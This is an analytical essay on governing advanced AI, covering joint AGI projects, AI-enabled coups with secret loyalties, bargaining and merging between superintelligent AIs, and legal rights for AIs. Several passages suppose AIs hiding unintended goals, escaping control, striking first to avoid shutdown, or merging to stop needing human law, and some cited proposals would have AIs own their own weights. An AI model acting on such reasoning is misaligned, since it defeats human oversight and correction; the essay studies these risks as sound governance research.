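The plan also has physical safeguards to stop the US from taking everything once AGI exists. Half of the computing power would be outside the US, and the leadership of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them unless six founders agreed.

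Forethought conceded that such a small group of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but thought it might be the only feasible alternative to one country making all the decisions. Joining would let the US share the cost, recruit foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. If it refused, its allies could threaten to withhold equipment or supply China instead. These threats are far outside current politics, but Forethought expected them to become more plausible if governments believed AGI was close and feared total disempowerment.

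### A company that anyone can buy into

A joint project could also belong to shareholders. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) described a single American company, which he called AGI Corp, that sells shares to people, funds and governments around the world, with a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. AGI Corp could buy its competitors and merge them into its own effort, and the American government would agree not to enforce competition law against it. The government could still set safety standards and halt development until the company met them. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, and some of the data centres would be abroad to make nationalisation harder.

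This is related to the argument from uncertainty, because people who don't know who will win can insure themselves by buying shares in the likely winners, if they can afford them. Bostrom thought that well-established property rights might hold up better than a new treaty, because rich and powerful people in many countries would want to protect their own shares. He also considered a version with several companies and took no position on which version was better.

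He compared the inequality of stock ownership with that of a project run by the US government, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in the project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because Americans make up about 4.2% of the world's population. He estimated 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's stock ownership. So the stock market, though very unequal, might spread the gains more widely than a project that all Americans owned equally.

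That comparison treats influence as proportional to money. In Bostrom's own example, one class of shares carries one vote each and another carries 1,000. If investors held a million ordinary shares and the founders held 2,000 of the special ones, the founders would own 0.2% of the company and have two thirds of the votes. Bostrom gave the numbers only as an illustration and wanted both profits and votes to be widely spread, but founders of technology companies would probably push for a share structure like this.

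### Why one project might be worse than several

Davidson and Hadshar examined what would change if the West, by which they mostly meant the United States, had one AGI project instead of several, either because the existing ones merged or because all but the leader shut down. They judged centralisation "probably net bad" and thought the question too uncertain for anyone to be very confident that it would be good. Hadshar does not oppose joint projects in general, since she also worked on Forethought's study of Intelsat.

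They mainly worried that a merger would concentrate power. Rival companies have the expertise to notice malpractice and a motive to expose it, and a merger would remove those rivals. Competition also pushes companies to offer their best systems soon, cheaply and to many people, while a sole project could keep its best systems for itself. By then these systems would be far more useful than chatbots, so people without access would lose a lot of influence over their own lives. The President could also be much closer to one project than to five.

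They also doubted that a merger would slow the race much. Teams inside one project can still compete, and governments could use regulation to restrain separate companies. Competition sometimes improves safety, because companies examine each other's systems and publish research to look responsible. Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, had similarly argued that if customers reward safe products, safety and performance may not conflict as much as they do in Bostrom's model of the race.

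The effect on the US lead over China is harder to predict. A project that pooled all American chips might gain a longer lead and use it to slow down at the most dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the American models. One big project would also be more bureaucratic. A commenter argued that a badly run organisation could easily progress more slowly than a well-run one with a tenth of the budget, and the reply was tentative agreement that a merger might slow the US down.

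People who argue for early merger often claim that centralisation will happen anyway, so it should be done well. Davidson and Hadshar agreed that if it is coming, it is better to push for a good version early, but they didn't think it was inevitable. Rising costs lead to fewer projects, but not necessarily to one. If training AGI cost $1 trillion and the market were worth $2.5 trillion, two companies could split the revenue and each still make a profit of $250 billion. Governments could be heavily involved through defence contracts without owning a single project.

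They acknowledged that they could be wrong if only a central project can keep its models from being stolen, or if governments fail to regulate several companies. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people in the field estimate. This difference probably explains much of their disagreement with those who want an early merger. Someone who thinks a race will most likely end with people losing control of AI should accept a much higher risk of concentrated power to avoid it.

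### When a few people no longer need everyone else

Later work has made the fear of concentrated power more specific. Anyone who seizes a country today needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. According to *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), advanced AI could end this dependence by doing their work. The interview covers three routes to seizing power: plotters could subvert the existing armed forces, a private group could build its own army of AI-controlled weapons, or elected leaders could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power.

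Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* says the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and warns that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. Three things would make a coup easier. Those in charge could make an AI workforce loyal only to them. Somebody could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so a system that seems to serve the public would favour a few people when it mattered. And a few people could have exclusive access to systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking.

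A merger makes exclusive access much more likely, since no other company would have anything comparable. Davidson and Hadshar thought it could also make secret loyalties harder to find, because there would be fewer independent experts to look for them. But they noted one point in a merger's favor, which is that chief executives find it easier to justify skipping the checks in a fierce race.

Better alignment doesn't necessarily help here. An AI that reliably obeys whoever runs the project won't escape control, but it is also the workforce a usurper would want. For most people, a successful coup might be as bad as losing control to the AIs, because in both cases nobody needs their consent any more.

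### Rules, kill switches and competition

People could, however, design the merged project to prevent all this, and Davidson and Hadshar themselves suggested several ways. The project could do only the basic training and the safety tests, then let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. The law could forbid the project to lobby politicians, buy advertisements or invest in the media, and require it to be open about what its systems can do.

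They answered that such rules are easier to reverse than competition. A company that stops selling good products loses customers to its rivals and may go bankrupt, whereas a monopoly that does so only breaks a rule, which somebody has to be strong enough to enforce. They had seen no convincing plan for stopping a central project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power.

This is a strong objection, but competition can disappear too. The leading company might use AI to speed up its own research until nobody can catch up. To prevent this, Davidson and Hadshar proposed that governments supervise the leader, make it offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and require it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best one. A government could drop these rules too, or a powerful company could defy them. If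 there were several companies, the leader's rivals would at least want the rules enforced. They could help less the further ahead the leader got, so the advantage of competition over rules may be large at first and small later.

Having several owners could provide checks that don't depend only on policy. In Forethought's consortium, a founder that holds a kill switch can use it without first persuading a court or regulator. Forethought also expected a coalition of democracies to be less likely to turn authoritarian than any one of them, because each member would fear the others and insist on safeguards, and because few democratic leaders want to be dictators.

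But nobody has tested these devices against a country that hosts half of the computers and has an advanced AI helping it get around them. Somebody must also unlock the weights to use the model, and it may be hard to lock them again. Even if the kill switches work perfectly and protect the founders from the US, they do little to protect other countries from the founders. Forethought itself listed concentration of power among its main hesitations about an international project compared with well-regulated private companies.

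### Whose seat it would be

Each design gives some people a seat at the table, but they are mostly governments and owners.

| Design | Whose consent it needs for major decisions | Who can gain without it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 | The US and some of its allies | Countries outside the first agreement |
| Forethought's consortium | The US and at least five other founders | Countries in good standing, and companies and individuals with shares |
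| AGI Corp | Holders of most of the votes, within limits set by the US government | Small shareholders, and people whose governments tax the profits |
| A project run by the US alone | The US government | Whoever it chooses |

Citizens of the founding countries could say that their governments represent them. That would be a seat of the second kind, held through an agent, and it depends on the agent knowing what is going on and having a say. The last time the US ran a secret project of this importance, to build the atomic bomb, only a handful of leaders in Congress knew it existed. Bostrom noted that Vice President Harry Truman didn't know about it until Franklin Roosevelt died and Truman became President.

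The girl in Azerbaijan would have less than that. If her country stayed in good standing, it would receive a small fraction of a percent of the consortium, which could still make her far richer than she would otherwise be. Her government could buy a stake and vote, but its vote would almost certainly not change the result. She would benefit from the merger only as long as the founders wanted her to, because they alone decide whether her country is still in good standing.

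## The case for leaving mergers to the AIs

An early merger requires people to bargain well and quickly about a world they can barely picture. They could instead leave the bargaining to the AIs, once the AIs are better at it. Rival AIs might then avoid wars that human rivals would fight, and nobody would have to set the terms without knowing what that world will be like. The parts of this argument come from several writers, some of whom would reject its conclusion. Dai, for example, expects AIs to merge easily but takes little comfort from it.

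The argument also needs a reason why human interests would still matter after a merger. Either an aligned AI could carry people's values into the merger, or the AIs could keep a shared law that protects human property.

### Reasons to wait

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) calls it a widely held view that people should put off long-lasting agreements until after a possible intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly accelerates its own progress. By then they would know more about the world and could have reflected on what they want from it. Children can't sign long-term employment contracts because adults suspect they don't fully appreciate what they would be giving up, and people who agreed today on how to divide up the galaxies would arguably be in the same position.

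Bad deals of this kind have happened on a smaller scale. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about stock markets, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. A similar mistake after the transition could be worse, because people whose labour is worth nothing can't earn their money back.

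But the voucher example also counts against leaving everything to the AIs. The sellers lost out because the buyers understood the vouchers better. If people wait, they will understand the future better than they do now, but the AIs they negotiate with will probably have learned much more. Waiting therefore helps people only if somebody who understands the deal is on their side.

Forethought still ended up favouring some early deals because of the argument from uncertainty. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also argues that some challenges will arrive before aligned superintelligence does, so people can't leave those challenges to it.

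### Treaties between superintelligent systems

In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered a world with several superintelligent systems, none of them dominant. A singleton could still form if one system made a second technological leap and overpowered the others, or if they united by treaty. A treaty could prevent wars and arms races, let everyone settle space at a sensible pace, and give them time to test the next generation of AI properly. Bostrom had earlier suggested that some of these coordination problems might be unsolvable as long as many independent agencies share the top level. He also warned that some kinds of singleton would add layers of bureaucracy, and that this drawback could outweigh the benefits of coordination.

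Large gains don't guarantee a treaty. States already forgo many such gains, often because neither side can be sure the other will comply. Better technology wouldn't necessarily fix this, because it would give AIs better ways to hide as well as better ways to inspect each other. An AI that designs a weapon inside a data centre, for example, leaves few physical traces.

Suppose A would have a 90% chance of winning a war against B, and both know it. They could avoid the damage of a war by rolling a ten-sided die instead, with B taking everything on a one and A taking everything otherwise. But if nothing binds A, it will start the war anyway whenever it loses the roll. B then has to win both the roll and the war, so its chance falls from 10% to 1%, and it has no reason to agree to the roll. A can't solve this by paying B to surrender, because it could simply take the money back afterward.

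Forethought discussed several ways in which advanced AI might make such promises hold. The examples concern the United States and China, but rival AIs could use the same methods:

- Both sides grow in proportion and retaliate against small violations. This works only if each can see what the other has, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about the future.
- Each side gives control of some of its forces to an AI that will punish violations, including those of its own side. The other side then has to check that this AI really does what its owner claims.
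- Both sides build a third party strong enough to enforce the deal, as the AIs in the scenario do with Consensus-1.

A world police force of humans has never been feasible, partly because everybody would want to capture it. If both sides designed an AI to control the force, they might be able to make it tamper-proof and easy to verify. Forethought was fairly unsure whether any of this would work, but more hopeful than not. In Dai's version of a merger, the original AIs hand everything to their successor, so none of them is left that could cheat.

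Sceptics in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a 2023 forum discussion, doubted that AIs would find it easy to merge. AIs may have no explicit goals to combine. Reading another AI's code might tell them about as much as people learn from each other's brain scans, and they would also struggle to test a copy of it safely. One reply was that AIs don't need explicit goals, because they could negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise. The closest human equivalent is perhaps having children together, though AIs would probably find it much easier and more reliable. That may be right, but each AI would still have to check the successor's values, which raises much of the same difficulty.

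Even if the sceptics are right, people may not be much safer. Another participant pointed out that the conquistadors took over large parts of the Americas while fighting each other.

### Enforcing a deal doesn't choose one

Two parties to a deal have to bargain over which efficient outcome they want. An outcome is efficient if neither party could do better without the other doing worse. They also have to enforce the deal so that neither cheats. Most of the reasons for optimism about AIs concern enforcement.

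Suppose two AIs can divide 100 galaxies, and a war would leave each with 20 on average. Any split from 20–80 to 80–20 would give both at least what they expect from war, and none of these splits wastes a galaxy. A perfect enforcer could hold the AIs to any of these splits, so it can't help them choose one. Nash's rule would give each AI 50. But Nash assumed that neither party is the better haggler, and an AI that expects to win by being stubborn has no reason to accept that assumption.

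Perfect enforcement could even make the bargaining worse. An AI that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to reject anything less than 70 galaxies. If two AIs do this before either learns what the other has done, they have demanded 140 galaxies between them and have to fight. Very intelligent AIs would foresee this danger and would be less likely than people to misjudge who would win, but one of them would still need a reason to back down.

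Efficiency also leaves out most of what people care about here. If people want galaxies too, giving each AI 50 and people none is just as efficient as giving each AI 49 and people two, because in either case nobody can gain a galaxy without someone else losing one. So the AIs could avoid war and keep their promises to each other while people get nothing.

### What an aligned AI could get for people

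People do much better if one of the merging AIs is aligned with them, and it may not need to be very powerful. In Dai's formula, let w be the weight that the joint successor gives to what people want, with the rest going to the other AI's goals. Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies, and people get 90 of a possible 100 points from having one to themselves and only 10 more from having the other 999. The other AI values every galaxy equally, at 0.1 points each. These numbers are invented, but many people would probably be happy with a single galaxy.

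| Weight on what people want (w) | Value to the successor of giving people one galaxy | Value of giving it to the other AI | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 × 90 = 0.90 | 0.99 × 0.1 ≈ 0.10 | People |
| 0.2% | 0.002 × 90 = 0.18 | 0.998 × 0.1 ≈ 0.10 | People |
| 0.05% | 0.0005 × 90 = 0.045 | 0.9995 × 0.1 ≈ 0.10 | The other AI |

People get their galaxy as long as their weight, w, is above roughly 0.11%. A weight of 1% gets them 90% of what they could want. If people also valued every galaxy equally, a 1% weight would get them nothing, just as AI 2 gets nothing in the all-solar merger.

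William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reached a related conclusion about trade in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They were writing mostly about people with different moral views, not rival AIs, but an aligned AI would be bargaining for one such view. Suppose most people want a fairly ordinary utopia, while a small group wants to create as much wellbeing as physically possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups could also trade because they differ in which places they prefer, how patient they are, or how much risk they accept. Sometimes they could share resources. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree on a society that is both blissful and wise.

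MacAskill and Moorhouse expected superintelligence to remove some of the obstacles to such trades. It could make contracts iron-clad, and huge numbers of AI delegates could spend as long as necessary looking for deals that suit everyone. But the trades also need favourable conditions:

- The groups have to want sufficiently different things. Two groups that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.
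- At least one side has to be fairly easy to satisfy. If both always want more and have their own best use for every resource, a compromise gains little.
- Power has to be spread widely enough that good values have somebody to bargain for them.
- The majority mustn't ban things that it cares little about and a minority values highly.

The need for somebody who is easily satisfied is also a reason not to wait. People who bargain now might get most of what they want from goods they would soon have enough of. Once they are very rich, they may care mainly about things they can never have enough of, and superintelligent advice might push them further in that direction. So it could take much more to satisfy them in a compromise later than it would today.

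An aligned AI may also be at a disadvantage in building the successor. A participant in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* noted that AIs with simple values would find merging easier. An AI that wants paperclips can check fairly easily whether a successor wants them too, while an aligned AI has to carry over values that nobody has managed to write down. If the aligned AI also has to let people shut it down, other AIs may refuse to merge with it.

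### Threats

MacAskill and Moorhouse considered threats a serious problem for trade. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he would probably have preferred a world without Alice. Iron-clad contracts don't obviously help, because whatever makes a promise credible can also make a threat credible.

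An aligned AI would be in Bob's position, because it cares what happens to people and a rival could threaten them. It might also be unwilling to make such threats itself, and could then lose most of its share even if nobody carried out a threat. If somebody did carry out threats, even rarely, the damage could outweigh all the gains from trade. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* includes the possibility that the future ends up worse than nothing.

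The AIs could agree to outlaw threats, but MacAskill and Moorhouse weren't sure that every party would accept such a law or that it would last, and they admitted that they hadn't looked into the problem closely. People publish little about threats, partly because learning about them can make them more likely.

### Hanson's law for retired humans

People might also do well among AIs that don't care about them. The economist Robin Hanson argued this in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), after a workshop where two dozen experts mostly agreed that it was very important for future robots to have the right values. He thought they had overlooked more important things. If you had to leave your country, he argued, you would want a new one where you could be near people you like, find work that uses your skills and buy good things cheaply, without much fear of being robbed or killed. You wouldn't choose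 it by how its people answered a values survey.

While robots are not much more capable than people, Hanson wanted them to be as capable and law-abiding as possible, because they would make good trading partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, people would be more like pensioners choosing a country to retire to, with few skills to sell and dependent on the locals to respect their property. Hanson expected this to work if robots used the same law with people as among themselves. The universe would be so rich by then that people could live comfortably on their "retirement income", though they would not have a central role in events.

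He added conditions in other posts. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he wanted robots to gain power gradually and respect the law at every step, so that they would have no more reason to exterminate people than people now have to exterminate retirees. *Seek Peace, Not Values* recommended that robots and people live intermingled, so that many alliances would include both. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he called strong legal enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts the most promising route. Enforcement would let older generations save for later and pay younger ones to preserve old loyalties.

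This would mainly protect people who own capital. According to *Superintelligence 17*, another reading-group summary of Bostrom's book, cheap machine workers could push human wages below what a person needs to live on. Capital would then earn all the income, and anyone without it would depend on charity or redistribution. Even owners would do better if the AIs shared human values. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* contrasts trading with the world economy and living in one whose deepest wish is to please you.

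Hanson didn't explain in detail why powerful robots would keep obeying the law. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, whose author at first found Hanson's idea unlikely, offers an explanation. It argues that law works because the members of a very large group commit in advance to side with whoever is attacked. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to win over members who hold most of the group's power, and anyone they approach might report them. Those who join also have to worry that they will be in the next minority to be robbed. Neither deterrent depends on empathy, so a large number of powerful AIs might keep protecting powerless people for their own safety.

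This protection weakens when power is concentrated. If three agents have as much power as everyone else combined, they can organise a takeover much more easily than millions could. It also weakens when the victims are clearly distinct from everyone else. Each AI can then expect the others to join in against people, and robbing people looks like a special case that the AIs won't repeat among themselves. The author therefore wanted a vast range of robots and robot-human mixtures, and thought separate laws for people and robots would be terrible.

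### Dai's objection

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai objected to Hanson's argument. Separate agents need law because their different goals might lead them to fight. AIs that can combine their goals in a joint successor don't need law to keep the peace among themselves, let alone the same law they use with people. Dai concluded that trying to preserve today's legal institutions for the AI era would probably be futile. He added that even if many people survived in retirement, most of the universe's potential would still be wasted.

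Mergers undermine both things that might keep the law stable. They leave fewer agents, and if only one is left, it has no reason to worry about being in the next minority. They also create a very clear line between minds that can merge and people, who can't.

Hanson found it implausible that AIs would be vastly better at coordination. He argued that coordination depends on many things besides values, and that even agents with identical values can coordinate badly. Dai replied that most of the difficulty seems to come from differences in values. He also thought that designers could explore a much wider range of minds than biological evolution has, and would favour minds that coordinate well because these would have a competitive advantage. A more moderate view is that AI will gradually make cooperation easier, just as cooperation has become easier over the past few centuries. Hanson's law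 would then have more time to work, but the AIs could still eventually stop needing it.

A defender of Hanson could also say that a merger doesn't have to cancel old obligations. When two companies merge, the new company usually inherits their debts and keeps paying their pensioners. But a court can force it to pay. If the AIs merge until no outside power can overrule the result, human property will probably survive only if at least one of them wanted to protect it and had enough influence to build that protection into the successor.

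## The case for settling terms now and merging later

If human interests survive a merger only when one of the AIs protects them, people could arrange that protection now and leave the merger for later. Several companies and countries would keep their own systems, so nobody would get the monopoly that Davidson and Hadshar feared. People, rather than the AIs alone, would settle terms such as how much weight a jointly owned system gives each owner's interests, what AIs may own, how a negotiating AI responds to threats, and who may inspect data centres.

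Most of the people who designed these instruments weren't thinking about mergers, and some of the instruments would work badly in one. Agreeing on terms may also be easier than keeping them, which requires someone who is still willing and able to do so once the AIs are stronger than the people who signed.

### Shared systems with shifting weights

Two nations could jointly own one powerful AI system, on terms that determine how it balances their wishes. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worried that if they can't agree on terms, each might build its own system and race the other, leaving both less time to make the systems safe. Critch, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wanted to make joint ownership more attractive.

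The obvious design is Dai's weighted sum, with weights that the owners fix at the start, but *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) showed that this fails when the owners disagree about how likely things are. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports the design when they agree on all these probabilities.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Half the cake is worth 20 points to each of them, and the whole cake is worth 30. Neither has seen it or cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure it's red and Bob is 90% sure it's green. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20 points. If it gives the whole cake to whoever is right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 points, so both prefer the bet. A robot with fixed weights would never make that bet. It halves the cake whatever the colour, unless one owner's weight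 is above two thirds, in which case that owner gets everything.

Critch and Russell proved that a joint system can be efficient in its owners' judgment only if it uses each owner's beliefs to estimate how much an action would help that owner. As events unfold, it must also multiply the weight it gives each owner's interests by the probability that owner had assigned to what happened.

Suppose two owners start with equal weights of 0.5, and something happens that owner A had thought 90% likely and owner B only 30% likely:

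- A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.
- B's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

These add up to 0.60. Dividing both by 0.60, so that the weights add up to 1 again, gives A 0.75 and B 0.25. In the cake example, a weight of 0.75 is enough for A to get the whole cake.

So owners who agree on equal weights haven't agreed on equal influence. Say A is an AI company, B is a group of governments acting for the public, and the same thing happens several times in a row:

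| Surprises of this size | B's weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 1.2% |
| 7 | 0.05% |

In the earlier example with 1,000 galaxies, people needed a weight of about 0.11% to get even one galaxy. B would fall below that with the seventh surprise. B would presumably learn from its mistakes, and the weights would stop changing once both owners predicted equally well. But B could regain the weight it had lost only by predicting better than A.

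B would sign this contract willingly because it expects to win the bets. That makes the contract dangerous for the public. An AI company can ask its own models what a world full of AI will look like, while most voters and officials will have worse advice. The public would be much like the Russians who sold their vouchers to people who understood them better.

Owners could reduce this danger by sharing what they know before they sign, because owners with the same beliefs keep their original weights. Critch and Russell suggested researching ways to do this, perhaps by offering owners a better weight in exchange for information. The owners could also agree on a minimum weight for the public. Judged by their own beliefs, this would usually make the agreement somewhat less efficient, but the protection seems worth it.

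The system's design binds it to the terms much more tightly than anything binds the owners. Critch and Russell noted that such a contract works only if the owners are still willing to uphold it after they learn who won the bets. An owner whose weight has dropped to 10% has a strong reason to get the system retrained or to build another one. The model doesn't cover owners who keep some control over the system after they create it, as real owners would.

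Once the system is too strong for its owners to interfere with, a party unhappy with the outcome can no longer break the contract, but nobody can correct a mistake in it either. If the system later merges with a rival, each group's weight is multiplied by the system's share of the joint successor. People with a weight of 25% in a system that gets 60% of the successor end up with 0.25 × 0.6, or 15%.

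### Giving AIs property to lose

A shared system protects only the people it has weights for. To give AIs a reason to keep the peace with everyone, Salib and Goldstein (2026) proposed in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that advanced AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. The purpose is to protect people, so the argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

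Under present law an AI is its owner's property. An owner who finds that a system only partly shares the owner's goals will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the system then has a reason to strike first. People can foresee this, which gives them a reason to strike even earlier. Salib and Goldstein used invented payoffs to describe the problem:

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
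| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because whoever broke it would leave no court to enforce it and perhaps no one to bring a claim. Salib and Goldstein also doubted that promising not to delete AIs would solve the problem. People would give something up every time they kept the promise, so AIs would expect them to abandon it, especially if people saw the AIs growing stronger and wanted to act while they still could. Whether the promise works also depends too much on the exact payoffs. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would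 have to give up 1,000 to make obeying as attractive to AIs as fighting. That would leave people with 2,999, and they would do better by leaving the AIs alone, which would tempt the AIs to attack.

Ordinary trade is different because both sides gain from it and courts can enforce each deal. People own the computers, so an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. In the model, each trade earns each side 3 points. After 1,667 trades, each side has more than 5,000 points, so neither would have done better by attacking at the start.

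Salib and Goldstein left out discounting, which means counting later gains for less. They wrote that including it would in general only mean more trades, but that is true only if the discount is tiny. If each trade counted for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 points, and a surprise attack would always be worth more. Trading can be worth more than attacking only if the discount stays below 0.06% per trade. A small chance after every trade that the AI stops needing people has the same effect as a discount. Bigger gains from each trade would help, and Salib and Goldstein expected the total gains to become astronomical, but the result is more fragile than their version suggests.

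They also cited evidence from human conflicts that trade can make people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less violence between the two groups today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. This is decent evidence about people but weaker evidence about AIs, since neither side in these cases could expect to become vastly more capable than the other and stop needing it.

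Courts would enforce the rights against companies and officials. Owning property would give AIs a reason to comply too, because a court could fine them, whereas an AI that owns nothing and expects to be deleted anyway has nothing to lose. Governments could go further and recognise an AI's property only as long as the AI doesn't use it to become more dangerous.

Salib and Goldstein conceded that the rights will do little good if human comparative advantage runs out. Comparative advantage means that an AI that does everything better than people might still hire them, because its own time could be worth more on other tasks. That reason disappears if another machine can do the work people would be hired for at less than it costs to keep a person alive. Salib and Goldstein also opposed letting AIs copy themselves freely, because an AI that easily coordinates with many copies might no longer have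 an incentive to keep the peace. A merger is an even closer form of coordination, so by the same reasoning, people who give AIs property should probably not give them the right to merge.

*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that AIs should own their weights and the computers they need, as inalienably as people own their bodies. A superintelligent AI would supposedly keep to this arrangement because the law would also protect it from other AIs. Dai's objection to Hanson applies here too, because the AIs could get the same protection by merging. Ownership would also give AIs a veto over mergers that people arrange, such as two companies combining their systems, long before people had any comparable veto over mergers among AIs.

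The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari and others worry that rights for AIs would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous one. Alexander and Simon (2026) replied in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that American law could require an off-switch even for AIs with the fundamental rights of a natural person, as long as the switch suspended and stored the system instead of destroying it. Quarantine and detention before trial already restrict people's freedom to protect the public. The worry would hardly apply if AIs only had rights like those of companies, because a government can dissolve a company.

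However, a right that a government can cancel is a weaker promise to AIs. Alexander and Simon themselves suspect that in life-or-death conflicts, only rights that no government can revoke may reliably get AIs to cooperate. So the easier rights are to revoke, the less they do to make AIs peaceful. An off-switch, legal or otherwise, also protects people only while someone can still use it.

### Promises to the systems that exist now

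A company can make promises to its AI without waiting for a change in the law. It might offer to store the AI's weights permanently and later spend some money on the AI's goals, if the AI admits to having goals its makers didn't intend. The company would then learn about the danger while it could still act. It might also pay an AI to report offers from rival systems. Such reports would have been very useful to DeepCent's managers in the scenario.

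Suppose an AI thinks it has a 5% chance of escaping and getting everything it wants, worth 100 points, and that otherwise it will get nothing. Hiding its goals is then worth 5 points. If the company offers 10 points for a confession and the AI thinks there's a 60% chance that the company will keep its promise, confessing is worth 6 points, so the AI confesses. At 40%, confessing is worth only 4 points, so the AI keeps quiet. The company doesn't have to offer much to an AI with such poor prospects, but the AI has to find the offer credible.

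Today an AI has little reason to trust its owner's promises. Salib and Goldstein pointed out that an owner can break a promise to an AI whenever it likes, because AIs can't make enforceable contracts. The AI also can't easily tell a real offer from one invented for a safety test. To make its promises more credible, a company could give the promised money and a copy of the AI's weights to an independent foundation, whose human trustees might be able to sue. The company could also keep small promises publicly for years, so that later systems learn about them from their training data.

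The promises that AIs make in return are probably worth less. A current model might promise people a share of whatever its successors gain, but it doesn't control those successors, which the company will train and which may have quite different goals. Even if the original AI becomes powerful itself, only a disposition to keep promises holds it to its word. So it's safer for people to bargain for things the AI can deliver immediately, such as a confession, than for good treatment in a future merger.

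### Preparing an agent for threats

An AI that represents people also has to deal with threats from rivals. Its principals could instruct it in advance never to give in, but if a rival doesn't believe this, or makes its threat anyway, people get hurt. A surrogate goal is a less risky instruction. It doesn't stop threats, but it tries to direct them at something that doesn't matter:

1. Before any negotiations, people give their AI an extra goal. It should strongly dislike something harmless that nobody would otherwise do, such as building a wall of a million orange bricks in an empty desert. It should pay as much to prevent the wall as to prevent an attack on a city.
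2. The AI lets its rivals inspect this change, so that they know it's real.
3. A rival that wants to extort something now compares its options. Threatening to build the wall will get it the same payment as threatening the city, with less risk of starting a war. It threatens to build the wall.
4. People's AI reacts just as it would have reacted to a threat against the city. If it pays, people lose what they would have lost anyway. If it refuses and the rival carries out the threat, there is an ugly wall in the desert and everyone in the city is alive.

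Suppose people would lose 100 points from an attack on the city, the rival demands 10, and people's AI gives in 80% of the time. People can expect to lose 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28 points without the surrogate goal and 8 with it. The rival can expect to gain 8 either way, so it has no reason to object.

The surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in the agents' instructions that leaves every side at least as well off, however the bargaining would have gone. Nobody has to know the 80% figure. If people's AI gave in only 20% of the time, the expected loss would fall from 82 to 2, and the rival would still lose nothing.

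The difficult part is making the AI react to both threats in the same way. If it gives in more easily to threats against the wall, rivals will threaten it more often. If it gives in less easily, they will go back to threatening cities. Even if it reacts identically, rivals might make more threats because they risk less, and people could then lose more in payments. The method also fails against a rival that actually wants the city destroyed.

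A surrogate goal binds only the agent that has it, and its effect depends on how well people designed that agent. It may still outlast the other instruments, because neither side gains by removing it. An aligned AI that became much more capable would probably want to keep its surrogate goal, or could adopt one itself if people had forgotten to give it one. The main reason to give an AI a surrogate goal early is that a rival may commit to a threat before the AI can adopt the goal itself.

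A merger, though, would put the AI's goals into the weighted sum, including its surrogate dislike of orange walls, so the joint successor might spend real resources guarding deserts. The terms of the merger would have to remove the surrogate goal.

### Treaties with inspectors

None of these instruments does much about a company or government that secretly builds a stronger AI system. States could deal with that by treaty, as they have tried to do with nuclear weapons. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows what such a treaty might look like. The draft aims to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and does not cover mergers.

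The draft would ban any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ calculations, and a new international agency would have to review runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Every country would have 120 days to move its larger groups of AI chips into facilities that the agency can monitor. This would apply to any group more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors could install cameras, measure how much power the chips use, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match.

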